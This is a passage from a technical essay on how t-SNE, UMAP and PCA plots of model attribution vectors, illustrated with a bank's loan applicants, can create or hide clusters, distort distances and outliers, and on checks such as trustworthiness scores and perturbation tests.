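SpRAy missed some cues because their attributions didn't form a cluster. Conversely, a plot can show clear groups when the explanations vary smoothly, so an analyst who brushes one may compare subgroups that the projection created.

### Separate islands

UMAP can show separate groups in data that has none. If the bank's attribution projection splits into two islands, the model's explanations may therefore not come in two distinct kinds, and many applicants may fall in between. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, Irizarry (2024) ran UMAP on 100 random points from a single normal distribution over three correlated variables, and it still separated them. A second set of points from the same distribution produced a different picture.

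The same can happen with real data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) projected 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue aged between 0 and 120 days. Two methods that suit continuous data showed the cells developing gradually with age. UMAP and especially t-SNE showed individual clusters, some of which may be real cell types, but not the gradual development.

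Neither method guarantees that a connected group stays connected on the map. Both mainly try to keep close neighbours together. If the bank's applicants form a continuous band, cutting it in two separates only the few neighbours on either side of the cut, so the penalty is small. According to *tsne visualization* (2025), people usually assume that these maps are continuous, which would rule out such a cut.

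A projection can also misplace applicants with mixed explanations. Suppose one group has attributions of −0.30 for debt ratio and 0 for years in the job, and another has 0 and −0.30. An applicant with −0.15 for each is halfway between the two groups. PCA would draw the applicant there, but UMAP's full-strength link to the nearest neighbour may pull the applicant into one of the islands, in which case the analyst would see no intermediate cases.

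A gap on a PCA plot is better evidence, because PCA never increases the distance between two cases. If the gap is 0.20 wide, every applicant on one side differs from every applicant on the other by at least 0.20.

### The genome map

False islands caused public controversy in February 2024, when a *Nature* paper from All of Us, a US programme that collects health and genetic data, included a UMAP plot of participants' genomes. The plot showed distinct clusters that seemed to match racial and ethnic groups. Kozlov (2024), in *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*, quoted Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, who feared that many people would see such figures as supporting the view that race and ethnicity are closely aligned with genetics. Alexander Bick, who co-authored the *Nature* paper, acknowledged that the figure "fell short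 of our intended goal" but defended the analysis.

Irizarry repeated the exercise with a smaller public dataset. It included African Americans and Puerto Ricans, who have both West African and European ancestry, along with people from Britain, Spain and Nigeria. UMAP placed the African Americans and Puerto Ricans in separate clusters, with a few members of each group in the other's cluster. PCA placed them along a continuum between the Europeans and the West Africans.

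The data were different, so this doesn't prove that the All of Us clusters were artefacts. A continuum on a PCA plot wouldn't be conclusive by itself either, because PCA can hide a real gap. But the continuum agrees with the known history of these populations, and the comparison shows that UMAP can turn gradual differences in ancestry into separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues projected 3,450 genomes from 26 populations and gave the same warning. A child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two.

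### Strong and weak clusters can give the same t-SNE plot

Even if two islands correspond to real groups in the attribution table, a t-SNE plot can't show how different the groups are. Bergam and colleagues prove this using the silhouette score, which compares an applicant's average distance $a$ to members of the same group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

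A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score of 0 means no separation. Suppose the bank's applicants form two groups, with a distance of 1 between any two members of the same group and 3 between members of different groups. The silhouette is (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67. Now add 100 to every squared distance:

| | Distance within a group | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
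| Original | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| After adding 100 to each squared distance | $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$ | $\sqrt{109}\approx10.44$ | 0.04 |

In the second table, applicants are only 4% further from the other group than from their own. Yet t-SNE treats the two tables identically. As in the earlier example with three applicants, the added constant $C$ cancels out of the affinities:

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

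The affinities are all that t-SNE uses from the table, so the same starting positions lead to the same plot.

One way to build the second table is to give each applicant their own extra column, with $\sqrt{50}$ for that applicant and 0 for everyone else. Any two applicants then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two of the new columns, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance.

The general theorem guarantees that, for any clustered dataset and any fraction $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose average silhouette is $\varepsilon$ times the original but whose possible t-SNE plots are exactly the same at every perplexity. The proof also uses the fact that multiplying all distances by the same number doesn't change the plot, because t-SNE rescales its neighbourhoods to match. Shrinking the original distances while adding a constant moves the silhouette continuously towards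 zero, so it takes every value between the original and zero.

Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The impostor's clusters were much weaker, but its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's. Analysts often run PCA before t-SNE, which breaks the exact equality, but in experiments with 1,000 points, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar t-SNE plots after PCA.

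Adding a constant leaves the order of the distances unchanged, so each applicant has the same nearest neighbours in both tables. The theorem therefore does not show that t-SNE creates clusters that are not in the data. The plot can correctly show which applicants are similar without showing whether the difference between the groups is large or trivial.

A second theorem is more worrying for tables in which all cases are almost equally far apart. Any layout that t-SNE can produce can come from a table whose squared distances are all within 1% of each other, or within any smaller margin. Bergam and colleagues obtained strikingly different plots of 200 nearly equidistant points by changing the distances very slightly. Points in high-dimensional data are often nearly equidistant. Those in a table of SHAP values for thousands of words might be, but those in a lending table dominated by three features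 probably would not.

### One added case can hide real clusters

A projection can also hide clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. When they added a single point at the average of the data, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot but remained clear on a PCA plot.

This happens because the average can be closer to each case than any other case is. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the squared distance between cases is 1 within a group and 3 across groups. With $n$ cases in total, the squared distance from each case to the average is $1-\frac{1}{2n}$, slightly less than 1, so the added point becomes every case's nearest neighbour. At a perplexity of 1, t-SNE gives all of a case's affinity to its nearest neighbour, so every case is linked only to the added point.

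Bergam and colleagues prove that at this perplexity, adding the point makes the t-SNE plots of clustered data (with a silhouette of 0.42) identical to those of data with no clusters. The proof doesn't cover the usual perplexities of 5 to 50, where the evidence is experimental. Adding 220 such points (about 10%) to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics halved the silhouette of the plot.

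Such a point can also occur without an attacker. For a linear model, SHAP values average zero in every column, so an applicant with average finances has a SHAP vector close to the average. In a lending table with a few important features, this applicant would have many equally close neighbours and would probably do no harm. The risk is greater when attributions are spread over hundreds of columns.

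### What the proofs leave open about UMAP

All these theorems depend on the t-SNE formula, and Bergam and colleagues tested UMAP only by experiment. UMAP's plot of the impostor cells had clusters like those of the original, but in different positions, so the exact equality doesn't hold for UMAP. UMAP was also very unstable on nearly equidistant data. A single added point disrupted UMAP's plot less than t-SNE's, but several could still change the shape of the clusters considerably.

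UMAP has a similar weakness, however. It subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before computing its weights, so adding 100 to every distance, rather than to every squared distance, leaves the weights unchanged. In the bank example, distances of 1 and 3 become 101 and 103, and the silhouette falls from 0.67 to 0.02, but the UMAP network stays the same. UMAP therefore can't show how strong the clusters are in this case either.

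*On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) analyses what the software actually optimises. It gives no guarantee that the resulting plots are faithful and warns against overconfidence in them. For t-SNE, earlier work cited by Bergam and colleagues proves that sufficiently well-separated, round clusters do appear as clusters. This makes t-SNE more trustworthy for finding strong groups than for ruling out weak ones.

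### The distance between islands

Suppose the plot has three islands, with young applicants close to self-employed ones and far from retired ones. An analyst might conclude that the model's explanations for young applicants resemble those for the self-employed. On a t-SNE plot, the distances between islands are poor evidence for this. If the self-employed are 10 neighbourhood widths ($\sigma_i$) away from a young applicant and the retired are 20, their affinities before normalisation are

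$$e^{-10^2/2}\approx 2\times10^{-22}\qquad\text{and}\qquad e^{-20^2/2}\approx 10^{-87}$$

Both are effectively zero, so they give t-SNE almost no basis for placing the self-employed closer. The result may depend mostly on the starting positions. UMAP links each applicant only to a limited number of neighbours, so the difference has no effect if those neighbours include no one from either group.

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, tested how well two-dimensional plots preserve the relative distances between cell types, using datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in individual cells. For each cell type, they ranked the other types by distance in the original data and again on the plot. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.4 or less for t-SNE and UMAP plots, and sometimes the order was reversed.

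They also argue that preserving all the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would take at least 1,842 dimensions. This figure comes from a general result that covers even the hardest datasets. A lending table with 30 columns needs at most 30 dimensions to preserve every distance exactly, and fewer if a handful of features dominate. Two dimensions may still be too few, but the problem is much less severe than with gene expression data.

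Distances on a PCA plot are more meaningful, but they can be shorter than the actual distances. If two subgroups are 0.10 apart on the plot and differ by 0.40 on the third component, their actual distance is $\sqrt{0.10^2+0.40^2}\approx0.41$. The analyst would conclude that the explanations are similar, although they are about four times as far apart as the plot shows.

### The density of an island

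A compact island in a t-SNE plot does not necessarily mean that a subgroup's explanations are uniform, nor a loose one that they vary, because t-SNE adjusts $\sigma_i$ to the crowding around each case. Suppose two subgroups are far apart and their points are arranged in the same pattern, but every attribution varies ten times as much in the second, so that the standard deviation for debt ratio is 0.02 in the first and 0.20 in the second. Then $\sigma_i$ is also ten times larger in the second subgroup, the affinities are identical, and nothing in them makes t-SNE draw one island larger than the other. UMAP makes a similar adjustment.

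Chari and Pachter looked for groups of three to eight cells that were either all close together or all far apart in the original data. In one mouse embryo dataset, they found more than 2.5 million such groups. A UMAP plot scattered the near and far groups in the same way, so a reader could not have told them apart.

Making one plot per subgroup is no better. If the attributions for women were a tenth as large as those for men but otherwise identical, t-SNE would give the same plot for both. PCA preserves the difference in size, as long as both plots use the same components and axes. But an island can look compact on a PCA plot because its members differ mainly on components that the plot leaves out.

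### Overlapping colours

Men and women can get different explanations even when their points mix on a PCA plot, because the groups may differ on a component that the plot leaves out. De Bodt and colleagues found a similar case in their genetic data. The first two components accounted for only 5.8% of the variance, and one group that overlapped with others on the plot separated from them along the third.

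t-SNE and UMAP plots can make groups look either more separate or more mixed than they are in the original space. Chari and Pachter combined data on mouse embryos that had developed inside and outside the womb, and measured how many of each cell's nearest neighbours came from the same source. With one way of preparing the data, the cells were well mixed in the original space but looked more separate on the plot. With another, some populations that were completely unmixed in the original space looked well mixed on the plot.

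They also compared two methods for merging data on pancreatic cells. Both mixed the cells about equally well, but the UMAP plots made one look successful and the other a failure. *scArchon*, a benchmark of models that predict how cells respond to a treatment, shows its results in PCA, t-SNE and UMAP side by side because some projections suggest more overlap than others. An analyst who compares explanations before and after retraining a model could be misled by a projection in the same way.

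Drawing order can also make colours appear to overlap or hide some of them entirely. If the software draws 50 applicants from a small subgroup first and 1,000 others on top, the small subgroup may disappear even if the projection is accurate. Drawing the larger group first would fix the picture.

### An isolated point

An analyst might look for unusual explanations by checking the points that stand apart. If no point does, the analyst might conclude that nobody's explanation is exceptional. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE limits how far any point can stand apart, whatever the data. They measure isolation by

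$$\alpha=\frac{\text{width of the empty strip between the point and the rest}}{\max(1,\ \text{largest distance between any two of the rest})}$$

With many cases, $\alpha$ on a t-SNE plot cannot exceed about 3.3, so if everyone else fits in an area 10 centimetres across, the empty strip between them and the applicant can be at most about 33 centimetres wide. This holds even if the applicant is a thousand times further away in the table.

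t-SNE can make an extremely remote applicant look less remote than they are. It normalises each case's affinities to sum to 1, so even this applicant has some affinity to the others. As the applicant's point moves away on the plot, its affinities there shrink, and beyond a certain distance the attraction exceeds the repulsion and pulls the point back.

An outlier at the limit of 3.3 would still be easy to see. In the experiments, however, $\alpha$ rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate. UMAP tended to place outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE did.

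These results seem to contradict Jeon and colleagues, whose review of 136 visual analytics papers rates t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for identifying outliers. Their rating relies mainly on a user study in which people identified outliers more accurately with these methods than with PCA. However, the review's outlier task includes deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster and finding points whose membership is uncertain, whereas the theorem is about points that are far from everything else.

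An analyst could therefore use t-SNE to look for applicants who don't fit into either of two groups, though it may place even these applicants inside one group. t-SNE is a poor choice for finding an applicant whose attribution is −3 when everyone else's is between −0.5 and 0.5, and PCA is more likely to show that applicant. But isolation on a PCA plot isn't conclusive. Chari and Pachter point out that PCA of equidistant points acts like a random projection, so a few points can look like outliers even though all of them are equally far apart.

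### How often analysts use the wrong projection

Jeon and colleagues started from 312 papers about visual analysis systems and kept the 136 that used a projection in a relevant way. More than half (75) used t-SNE, and 31 used UMAP. Two coders identified seven tasks the papers used their plots for and matched each task with suitable methods. In the table, MDS stands for multidimensional scaling, which is designed to preserve all the distances between cases. The second column restates each task as a question about explanations.

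| Task | Question about explanations | Suitable methods | Share of papers using a suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding neighbours | Whose explanation is like this applicant's? | t-SNE, UMAP | High |
| Finding outliers | Whose explanation doesn't fit a group? | t-SNE, UMAP | High |
| Finding clusters | Do the explanations form groups? | t-SNE, UMAP | High |
| Judging distances between points | How different are two applicants' explanations? | PCA, MDS | Much lower |
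| Judging how separate classes are | How clearly do the explanations of approvals and rejections differ? | PCA, MDS | Much lower |
| Judging distances between clusters | Which groups have the most similar explanations? | PCA, MDS | Much lower |
| Judging the density of clusters | In which group do explanations vary most? | PCA, MDS | Much lower |

Comparing the explanations of known subgroups mostly involves the last four tasks, for which researchers most often chose an unsuitable method. UMAP had the highest ratio of misuse to use. The pattern was similar among papers published after two well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP, so the guides don't seem to have solved the problem.

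The review counts a mismatch between method and task as misuse, whether or not it led to a false conclusion. It ignores settings such as perplexity because almost none of the papers reported them. About half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse, although using PCA to look for clusters is more likely to hide a group than to invent one. The figures are therefore better evidence of how carelessly researchers choose projections than of how many published findings are wrong.

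To find out why this happens, the team interviewed 12 researchers who use projections, six in visual analytics and six in other fields. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to criticise the alternatives. Five followed recommendations from colleagues, and two asked ChatGPT. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Eight adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was attractive or easy to interpret, usually one with well-separated groups. An analyst who adjusts a projection of attributions this way is choosing the settings most likely to exaggerate the differences between subgroups.

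The team then interviewed eight specialists in projection methods, who all agreed that misuse persists. Their agreement is weak evidence of how common misuse is, because the team recruited people who had written papers about the problem. Five said misuse persists because t-SNE and UMAP have polished, well-maintained software, which makes other methods harder to try. Two suggested that people are naturally drawn to plots with clear clusters.

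*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) looks outside visualisation research, at biology, chemistry, physics and business, and finds that PCA is much more common there than t-SNE or UMAP. Researchers in these fields often use the plots to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore data, and the review warns that this can lead to biased or spurious interpretations.

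### Whether to explore with these plots at all

Chari and Pachter conclude that two-dimensional plots of cell data are counterproductive even for exploration. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original data with its 30 nearest neighbours on t-SNE and UMAP plots. The average Jaccard distance between the two sets was consistently above 0.7, which corresponds to sharing fewer than about 14 of the 30 neighbours. They also built a method that forces any dataset into the shape of an elephant. On two measures of how well a plot preserves distances and variation, the elephant plots scored as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP.

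Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not try to preserve. They repeated the comparison on the same three datasets with measures of neighbourhoods and cell types:

| Measure (10 nearest neighbours) | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and the elephant |
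|---|---|---|
| How often the neighbours on the plot correctly indicate a cell's type | Over 90% | Under 62% |
| Share of original neighbours that remain neighbours on the plot | Over 15%, but under 40% | Under 5% |

Even t-SNE and UMAP change most of a cell's exact neighbours, but the new neighbours are usually cells of the same type. The type labels came from earlier clustering, which could have favoured some methods, so Lause and colleagues also simulated a dataset with known types. Only t-SNE and UMAP separated those types.

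One result from Lause and colleagues supports both sides. The silhouette score of the cell types was much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP plots than in the original data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are uninformative and may not be worth preserving. The theorems of Bergam and colleagues would also lead one to expect this result from plots that exaggerate clusters. Such exaggeration makes a plot easier to read when the types are known to be distinct, but misleading when the question is whether distinct types exist.

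Chari and Pachter found that predicting a cell's type from its 50 nearest neighbours worked less well on two-dimensional plots than in higher-dimensional data, whereas Lause and colleagues found similar or better accuracy on the plots with 10 neighbours. The two teams used different datasets for these tests, so the results don't directly contradict each other. A larger neighbourhood is also more likely to extend beyond a small group.

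Although the titles of their papers suggest a sharper disagreement, both sides accept that the plots distort distances and that analysts should not use them for further calculations. Kobak and Berens (2019) had already warned in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* that naive use of t-SNE misrepresents the large-scale structure of the data. De Bodt and colleagues, a group of 21 that includes Kobak and UMAP co-inventor McInnes, write that a plot should not support definitive scientific statements.

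They defend the plots because they help researchers notice things they weren't looking for. Members of the group had used them, for example, to find a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts and to spot duplicated samples. They also point out that clustering algorithms get less criticism, although these force every case into a category and may distort the data more. An analyst who replaced UMAP with K-means would still get separate groups, even if the explanations varied continuously.

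Lause and colleagues have the better argument about exploration, because a plot that puts similar cases together can suggest subgroups even if it gets the distances wrong. But biologists have independent reasons to expect distinct types of cell, whereas a bank has no comparable reason to expect distinct types of explanation. The evidence from cells therefore supports using an attribution projection to find applicants with similar explanations more than it supports treating the separate clusters in the plot as distinct types.

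### When the attributions are wrong too

An attribution projection can also be misleading because the attributions themselves contain errors. Suppose a sampling method such as KernelSHAP adds an independent random error with standard deviation $\tau$ to each of $d$ attributions. The expected squared distance between applicants $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\phi(a)-\hat\phi(b)\rVert^2=\lVert\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert^2+2d\tau^2$$

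where $\hat\phi$ is the estimated vector and $\phi$ the correct one. With 30 features and $\tau=0.03$, the errors add 0.054 on average to every squared distance. This is close to the constant in the t-SNE theorem. The cancellation is helpful here, because it lets t-SNE ignore much of the noise and still show strong groups. Bergam and colleagues mention this as a possible benefit.

But the added amount varies between pairs, in this example with a standard deviation of about 0.014. Two applicants whose correct vectors are 0.05 apart have a squared distance of 0.0025, which is much smaller than that variation, so the errors largely determine which of several similar applicants appears closest. The projection then arranges the points around these partly random neighbours. Running the explanation method again could therefore rearrange the inside of an island, even if the projection uses the same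 settings and random seed.

Errors may also be larger for some subgroups than for others. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.01 for long-term employees and 0.05 for recent hires. The errors add 0.006 to the squared distances among long-term employees and 0.15 to those among recent hires. PCA may show the recent hires as more spread out, which an analyst could mistake for greater variety in the model's reasoning. t-SNE and UMAP adjust for the spread and may draw both groups at similar density, hiding that the explanations for recent hires are much less reliable.

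Systematic errors in the attributions can create an island that reflects the explanation method rather than the model. Suppose the model treats two groups alike, but LIME overstates the effect of debt ratio by 0.10 for one of them because its straight-line fit is poor there. If the other attributions vary little, t-SNE may show two clear islands. These match the attribution table, which contains the error, so a score that measures only the projection's distortion would not detect it. Finding the error requires comparing the attributions with the model's behaviour.

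## Testing a visible pattern before relying on it

Suppose the bank's analyst randomly sets aside half of the 10,000 applicants without looking at them, and uses UMAP to project the SHAP vectors of the other 5,000. A small island of 60 applicants appears, with an average attribution for income of −0.10, compared with 0 for everyone else. The model may treat these applicants differently, but the island could also result from random error in the attributions, distortion in the projection, or the analyst looking in many places until something stood out. The checks below cover the attributions first, then the plot, and finally the applicants who were set aside.

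### New seeds for the attributions

KernelSHAP and LIME rely on random sampling, so a second run with a new seed gives slightly different attributions for the same people. An average over 60 people might seem safe, because random errors usually cancel out. They don't fully cancel here, because the analyst picked these 60 partly for their errors. Suppose the correct income attributions have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the sampling errors have one of 0.04, both following bell curves. Applicants with estimates 0.10 below average then have correct attributions that are, on average, only

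$$0.10\times\frac{0.03^2}{0.03^2+0.04^2}=0.036$$

below it. A second run draws new errors, so the same 60 people would average about −0.036 instead of −0.10. The analyst should therefore keep the list of people fixed and recompute their attributions, rather than brush the new plot.

Exact methods such as TreeSHAP return the same numbers every time, so they automatically pass a check that reruns the explanations with new random seeds. For these methods, the analyst can instead change the sample of applicants that represents the average. New seeds also don't reveal systematic errors, such as a poor straight-line fit in LIME.

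### New runs of the projection

How much a UMAP plot changes between runs depends heavily on the data. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) projected 31 datasets with UMAP's default settings. They made 1,000 projections of each dataset with fewer than 100,000 points, 100 of each larger dataset with fewer than 2 million, and 10 of each remaining dataset. They compared each projection with the first for that dataset by Procrustes distance, which is the mismatch that remains after shifting, rotating and rescaling one plot to fit the other.

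Some datasets looked different on each run. For a set of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters and outliers changed, so two analysts using the same data and settings could disagree about how many groups there are.

A pattern can appear in every UMAP run without being present in the underlying distribution. Points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution gave nearly the same plot every time, with dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have. The median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to a single run. This is probably because UMAP builds its network of neighbours from the data, so a chance clump in the sample is part of that network in every run. A new seed changes only how the software draws the network.

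Changing the data slightly is a better test of a pattern than changing only the seed. Nylund and colleagues added random noise or projected random subsamples, then combined the results. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced overfitting without greatly affecting average quality scores. Larger amounts damaged small neighbourhoods but improved several measures of large-scale structure.

To combine the runs, Nylund and colleagues align the plots and take the median position of each point. They prefer this to the mean because a point that alternates between two places should not end up halfway between them. But taking the median of each coordinate separately can still produce a position that no run contained. For example, (0, 0), (1, 5) and (5, 1) have the median (1, 1).

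The study also included other displays, such as ellipses that show how far each point moves. On a dataset of human activities, two clusters had small ellipses, while some points between them had large ones. An analyst can use the ellipses to see which individual cases to distrust. The study did not test whether people read these displays correctly, and it covered only UMAP with one group of settings.

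The bank's analyst can project each set of recomputed attributions to see whether the island still appears despite errors of the size that the explanation method actually makes. Leaving out a random 10% of applicants each time tests whether the island depends on particular people. In each run, the analyst can find the ten points nearest to each of the 60 applicants and count how many are also among the 60. The analyst should also try other neighbour counts and a PCA plot, where a gap is stronger evidence.

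### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two standard scores measure how well a plot preserves neighbourhoods. Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, define trustworthiness, which penalises false neighbours, and continuity, which penalises missing ones:

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

$$C(k)=1-\frac{2}{Nk(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}\big(\hat r(i,j)-k\big)$$

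$N$ is the number of cases, and $k$ is the number of nearest neighbours considered for each case. $U_k(i)$ contains the cases among the $k$ nearest to $i$ on the plot but not in the table, and $V_k(i)$ contains those among the $k$ nearest in the table but not on the plot. The rank $r(i,j)$ is 1 if $j$ is the nearest case to $i$ in the table, 2 if second nearest, and so on. $\hat r(i,j)$ is the same rank on the plot.

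Suppose five applicants differ in only one attribution, with values of 0, 0.020, 0.035, 0.054 and 0.080. A plot keeps them in order but inserts a wide gap between B and C, creating two islands. With $k=1$:

| Applicant | Nearest in the table | Its rank on the plot | Nearest on the plot | Its rank in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | B | 1 |
| B | C | 2 | A | 2 |
| C | B | 3 | D | 2 |
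| D | C | 1 | C | 1 |
| E | D | 1 | D | 1 |

The factor in front of the sums is 2/(5 × 1 × 6) = 1/15. The false neighbours of B and C each have a rank of 2, one more than allowed, so trustworthiness is 1 − 2/15 = 0.87. The missing neighbours have ranks of 2 and 3, one and two more than allowed, so continuity is 1 − 3/15 = 0.80.

With more applicants, the same error barely lowers the scores. Suppose 1,000 applicants are evenly spaced along a line and a plot cuts the line in the middle. With $k$ set to 10, trustworthiness rounds to 1.00 and continuity is 0.9985. The plot shows two islands that aren't in the data, but the scores stay high because only the few applicants beside the cut have lost any neighbours.

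Scores for individual points make the cut visible. *Channel Charting* and its follow-up, which map the positions of mobile users from radio signals, use such scores. *Channel Charting* (2018) defines the trustworthiness of one point as

$$T_i(k)=1-\frac{2}{k(2N-3k-1)}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big)$$

and *Model-Based Approaches to Channel Charting* (2022) gives the matching formula for continuity. An applicant right beside the cut has a continuity of only 0.75. If low values line one edge of an island, the projection has probably torn it away from something.

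The overall score is the plain average of the individual scores, so it can also hide a subgroup that is badly placed throughout. If 50 of 1,000 applicants average 0.60 and the other 950 average 0.98, the overall trustworthiness is 0.96. A score of 0.60 is only a little better than chance, since random neighbourhoods score about 0.5, according to Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues (2003), in *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*. They suggest removing the least trustworthy cases from the plot and studying them separately, and in one analysis they removed the worst 10% of genes. An analyst who did this with applicants would need to check whether one subgroup made up most of the 10% removed.

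The *trustworthiness* function in the Python library scikit-learn returns only the overall average, so the analyst has to compute subgroup scores separately. It also requires $k$ to be less than half the number of cases. For questions about clusters, Jeon and colleagues recommend measures designed for them, such as steadiness and cohesiveness. Steadiness drops when groups on the plot are not groups in the data, and cohesiveness drops when the plot splits groups that exist in the data.

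### Points that could easily have landed elsewhere

An applicant can also have a good neighbourhood score even though a slightly different attribution would have put them in another cluster. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2025), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, test for this by changing one case's values, finding its best new position while every other point stays fixed, and measuring how far it moves.

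The shortcut works only if changing one case barely affects the others. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing t-SNE plots with and without one extra case. The difference was 4% to 7% of the plot's overall size with 1,000 cases and 3% to 4% with 5,000.

They then moved a case gradually from the centre of one cluster to the centre of another that overlapped it. Around halfway, a slight further change made the case's best position on the plot jump from one cluster to the other. This is why applicants with mixed explanations can appear inside separate clusters, where the plot does not show that their explanations are mixed.

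The perturbation score measures the largest such movement:

$$\max_{e}\;\lVert f_i(r_i+\lambda e)-y_i\rVert$$

Here $r_i$ is the applicant's row in the table, $y_i$ is the current position, and $f_i$ gives the best position for a changed row. The direction $e$ runs both ways along the first three principal components, and the user chooses the length $\lambda$. For attributions, a sensible $\lambda$ is the size of the error found by rerunning the explanation method. If an error of that size could move an applicant to another island, the analyst shouldn't rely on which island the applicant is in. The score can miss problems in directions other than those three.

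Liu and colleagues tested the score on t-SNE plots of 2,000 photographs in ordinary categories and 1,000 images of textures. Some textures appeared in the clusters for deer, trucks and cars. The score distinguished these from genuine members with an average AUROC of 0.75, meaning that a misplaced texture scored higher than a genuine member about three times in four. Kernel PCA, an established method for finding unusual data, reached 0.70. The score can help suggest which images in a cluster to inspect, but it is not accurate enough to decide which ones belong there.

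A second measure, the singularity score, detects small false fragments. It is the inverse of the smallest curvature of t-SNE's penalty around a point. If the penalty is nearly flat in some direction, the score is high and a tiny change in the data can move the point a long way. High scores scattered at random usually mean that the perplexity is too low. For 421 mouse stem cells, using this score led to a perplexity of 25. An earlier method, scDEED, led to a perplexity of 3, which produced many false fragments.

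On a laptop, the exact perturbation score took 35 seconds per point in a 5,000-image dataset. At that rate, scoring every applicant would take two days, but scoring only the island's 60 applicants would take about 35 minutes, or 7 with an approximation. Liu and colleagues caution that neither score captures every distortion, since starting positions and other settings can also cause problems.

Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, describe a faster method that also shows which columns affect a point's position. FADEx takes an applicant's nearest neighbours in the table and fits a linear formula that converts differences in their rows into differences in position. It finds the matrix $J$ that minimises

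$$\sum_{\ell} w_\ell\,\lVert (y_\ell-y_i)-J(r_\ell-r_i)\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert J\rVert^2$$

where closer neighbours have larger weights $w_\ell$ and the second term keeps the fit stable. The largest singular value of $J$, written $s_1$, is the most that the projection stretches distances around the applicant. After rescaling both spaces to the same range, a value above 1 means stretching and one below 1 means shrinking. Across seven datasets, this measure correlated with a simpler ratio of distances at between 0.37 and 0.92.

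FADEx also scores the importance of each column $j$ to the position:

$$|v_{1j}\,r_{ij}|+\frac{s_2}{s_1}\,|v_{2j}\,r_{ij}|$$

The vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the directions in the table that most affect the position. In a t-SNE plot of cat and dog photographs, these scores showed that two small clusters had formed around wire fences and grids, regardless of the animal behind them. An analyst could also use the scores to identify which attributions group the points in an island.

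Attribution projections call for caution for three reasons. First, the formula multiplies by the value in the table, so a column in which the applicant's attribution is exactly zero always scores zero. If debt ratio matters for everyone except the people in one island, it would therefore score zero for them, even though it is the column that defines the island. Second, the recommended neighbourhood is about 10% of the dataset, or 500 applicants here, so most of the neighbours of someone in an island of 60 would be outside it. Third, the method assumes that positions change smoothly, but Liu and colleagues found jumps between clusters, where the analyst most needs a reliable answer. Meneses and colleagues provide a way to check the fit by estimating $J$ from 70% of the neighbours and predicting the direction of the other 30%.

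### Back to the full attribution vectors

The most direct check is to find each of the 60 applicants' nearest neighbours using their full attribution vectors rather than their positions in the plot, leaving out any weights added during the exploration. If most of those neighbours are outside the 60, the projection created the island.

van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, apply a similar idea to the network that t-SNE or UMAP builds before drawing anything. Their precision is the share of a case's link weight that goes to cases with the same label:

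$$\text{precision}_i=\frac{\sum_{j\ \text{same label}}w_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

An applicant with links of weight 1 and 0.5 to recent hires and 0.5 to someone else has a precision of 0.75 for the label "recent hire". Precision alone tends to favour small neighbour counts, so we also need recall, a measure of how much of its own group a case is linked to. When an expected group is missing from the plot, either the layout failed to show it or it is not in the network, in which case no layout can recover it.

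van der Hoorn and colleagues designed these measures for labels that exist before the projection. With labels taken from a brush, high precision proves less. On the line of 1,000 evenly spaced applicants with ten neighbours each, only 30 of the 10,000 links cross the middle. Precision would average 0.997 for the two halves, and nearly the same for a cut almost anywhere else.

To find out whether there is a real gap, the analyst can compute one number per applicant,

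$$s_i=(m_{\text{island}}-m_{\text{rest}})\cdot\phi_i$$

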